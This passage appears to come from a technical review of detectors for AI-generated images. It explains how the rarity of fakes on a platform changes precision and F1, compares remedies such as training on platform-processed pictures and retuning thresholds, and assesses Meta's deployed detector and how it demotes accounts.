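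Nearly all these tests contain equal numbers of real and fake pictures, but fakes may be much rarer on a platform. Suppose detector A catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real pictures, while detector B catches 70% and wrongly flags 1%. Here is what each would do with 10,000 pictures.

| | A, half fake | B, half fake | A, 1% fake | B, 1% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 4,750 | 3,500 | 95 | 70 |
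| Real pictures flagged | 500 | 50 | 990 | 99 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

A is clearly better on the balanced test, and B is more than three times as good when fakes are rare, although neither detector has changed. If r is the share of fakes caught, f the share of real pictures flagged and π the prevalence of fakes, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f + \pi}$$

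The two detectors have equal F1 scores when the share of fake pictures, π, is about 0.195, and B has the higher F1 when the share is lower. At 1% prevalence, A catches 25 more fakes than B but raises 891 more false alarms, or about 36 for each extra fake.

AUC does not depend on prevalence, because it compares a random fake picture with a random real one, however many there are of each. This makes AUC easy to compare across datasets, but a platform can't use it to choose a detector. If detectors A and B gave only yes/no answers, their AUCs would be 0.925 and 0.845 at every prevalence, so A would always rank first.

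The reversal also appears in the TrueFake results. On shared pictures, CLIP-D detected 91% of the fakes and P2G only 56%, but CLIP-D wrongly flagged about 6% of the real pictures and P2G practically none. With half the pictures fake, F1 is 0.92 for CLIP-D and 0.72 for P2G. With 1% fake, F1 is 0.22 for CLIP-D and would be at least 0.55 for P2G, even if P2G's published 100% accuracy on real pictures was rounded up from 99.5%. At that rate, CLIP-D, which Dell'Anna and colleagues single out as the best detector on shared pictures, would be a poor choice for a platform that takes down every picture the detector flags.

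### Remedies and what they gained

Training on pictures from platforms brought the largest measured gains. Adding the Twitter pictures to the training data raised the AUC of the four detectors on ITW-SM by 0.12 to 0.23. Some of this gain could come from a shortcut, since the added fakes came from Twitter and the added real photographs did not. But the detectors also improved on Synthbuster, whose fakes never passed through a platform, so they must have learned something more general.

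More data was not always better. With 200,000 of the Twitter fakes instead of 600,000, SPAI's AUC was within 0.01 of its best, while NPR's fell to 0.44, worse than guessing. NPR detects one specific trace of the generator and seems to learn other features poorly.

An easier alternative is to compress, blur and crop the training pictures to imitate the platform's processing. This raised the AUC on ITW-SM from 0.82 to 0.92 for DMID and from 0.91 to 0.98 for SPAI. AIGIBench found little benefit from altering its training pictures, but it tested rotation, colour changes and masking, which do not imitate Facebook's processing of photographs.

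Konstantinidou and colleagues also gave the detectors the most textured parts of each image instead of its centre. This raised DMID's AUC from 0.84 to 0.92 but lowered NPR's from 0.80 to 0.76. Together, all their changes improved AUC by an average of 26.87%.

AIGIBench shows that a detector's overall accuracy can rise while it catches fewer fakes. Cropping the test images instead of shrinking them raised SAFE's accuracy from 64.9% to 79.9%. Its accuracy on real images rose from 63.3% to 96.8%, but the share of fakes it caught fell slightly, from 66.5% to 63.0%.

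New thresholds cost almost nothing, but none of these studies measured what they gain. Ren and colleagues ruled them out on purpose, to imitate a user who installs a detector and leaves the settings alone. A rough estimate is possible if the scores of real and fake pictures follow two bell curves of equal width. On a balanced test, the best threshold then gives an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

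where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. An AUC of 0.8 allows an accuracy of 72%, so some of the detectors that Ren and colleagues scored below 50% could gain more than 20 points. An AUC of 0.54, the average for ready-made detectors on the distorted REALIS pictures, allows only 53%. A new threshold can repair shifted scores, but nothing can be done with it once the compression has removed the evidence. Evaluators also need labelled pictures from the platform to choose the threshold, and at a prevalence of 1% the best threshold for F1 would be much higher than on a balanced test.

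The RRDataset study tested a revised prompt that warned vision-language models about the effects of sharing and re-digitisation and told them to concentrate on the content of the picture. GPT-4o's average accuracy over the three conditions rose from 84.1% to 87.5%, and its biggest gain was 5.5 points on re-digitised pictures. Grok 2 gained 6.6 points on re-digitised pictures but lost 1.6 on shared ones.

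### A detector in daily use

Image generators keep changing, so a detector trained once will fall behind. Meta's pipeline for Yang and colleagues' detector therefore keeps collecting new posts using keyword rules and retrains the model on them. The model is small, with a three-billion-parameter language component, and it uses both the text and the image of a post.

Across all platforms, the detector's precision is 0.886 and its recall is 0.853. It does best on Threads, where both figures are above 0.91. Recall is lowest on Facebook (0.818) and slightly higher on Instagram (0.835).

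These scores use labels from the same keyword pipeline that produced the training data, so the model and the labels may share mistakes. One experiment suggests how this could happen. The team normally hides 90% of the text during training so that the model has to use the pictures. When they skipped this step, precision rose to 0.956 and recall dropped to 0.500, apparently because the model had learned to spot posts that mention AI and missed fakes that don't.

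The test on Chameleon, an outside collection of realistic fakes and photographs, is better evidence. The Meta model got 86.0% right without any training on that set, while the best of ten earlier detectors got 62.6%. A classifier that called every picture real would get about 56%. Yang and colleagues don't report how an older version of their model does on new posts, so it is unknown how much the continual updates help.

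Precision would be lower on a natural mix of posts. In the data for the last stage of training, 15% of the posts are AI-generated. If the test data have the same share, the published scores imply that the model wrongly flags about 1.9% of the posts that are not AI-generated. If only 1% of posts were AI-generated, precision would be about 0.31, so about two out of three flagged posts would be false alarms.

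Meta limits the harm from false alarms by judging accounts instead of single posts. The detector checks every post with more than 500 views, which is millions of posts a day. The system then identifies accounts that post AI-generated content excessively and, except for those with high engagement, shows them less often to new and occasional users. A few false alarms on one account therefore matter less, unless the detector repeatedly mistakes that person's style for AI generation.

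After six weeks, an A/B test (a comparison with users who didn't get the change) showed 0.21% more views among occasional users and 0.22% more sessions among young adults. These are gains in engagement and don't measure how many fakes the detector missed. They would look the same if the demoted accounts were dull rather than fake.
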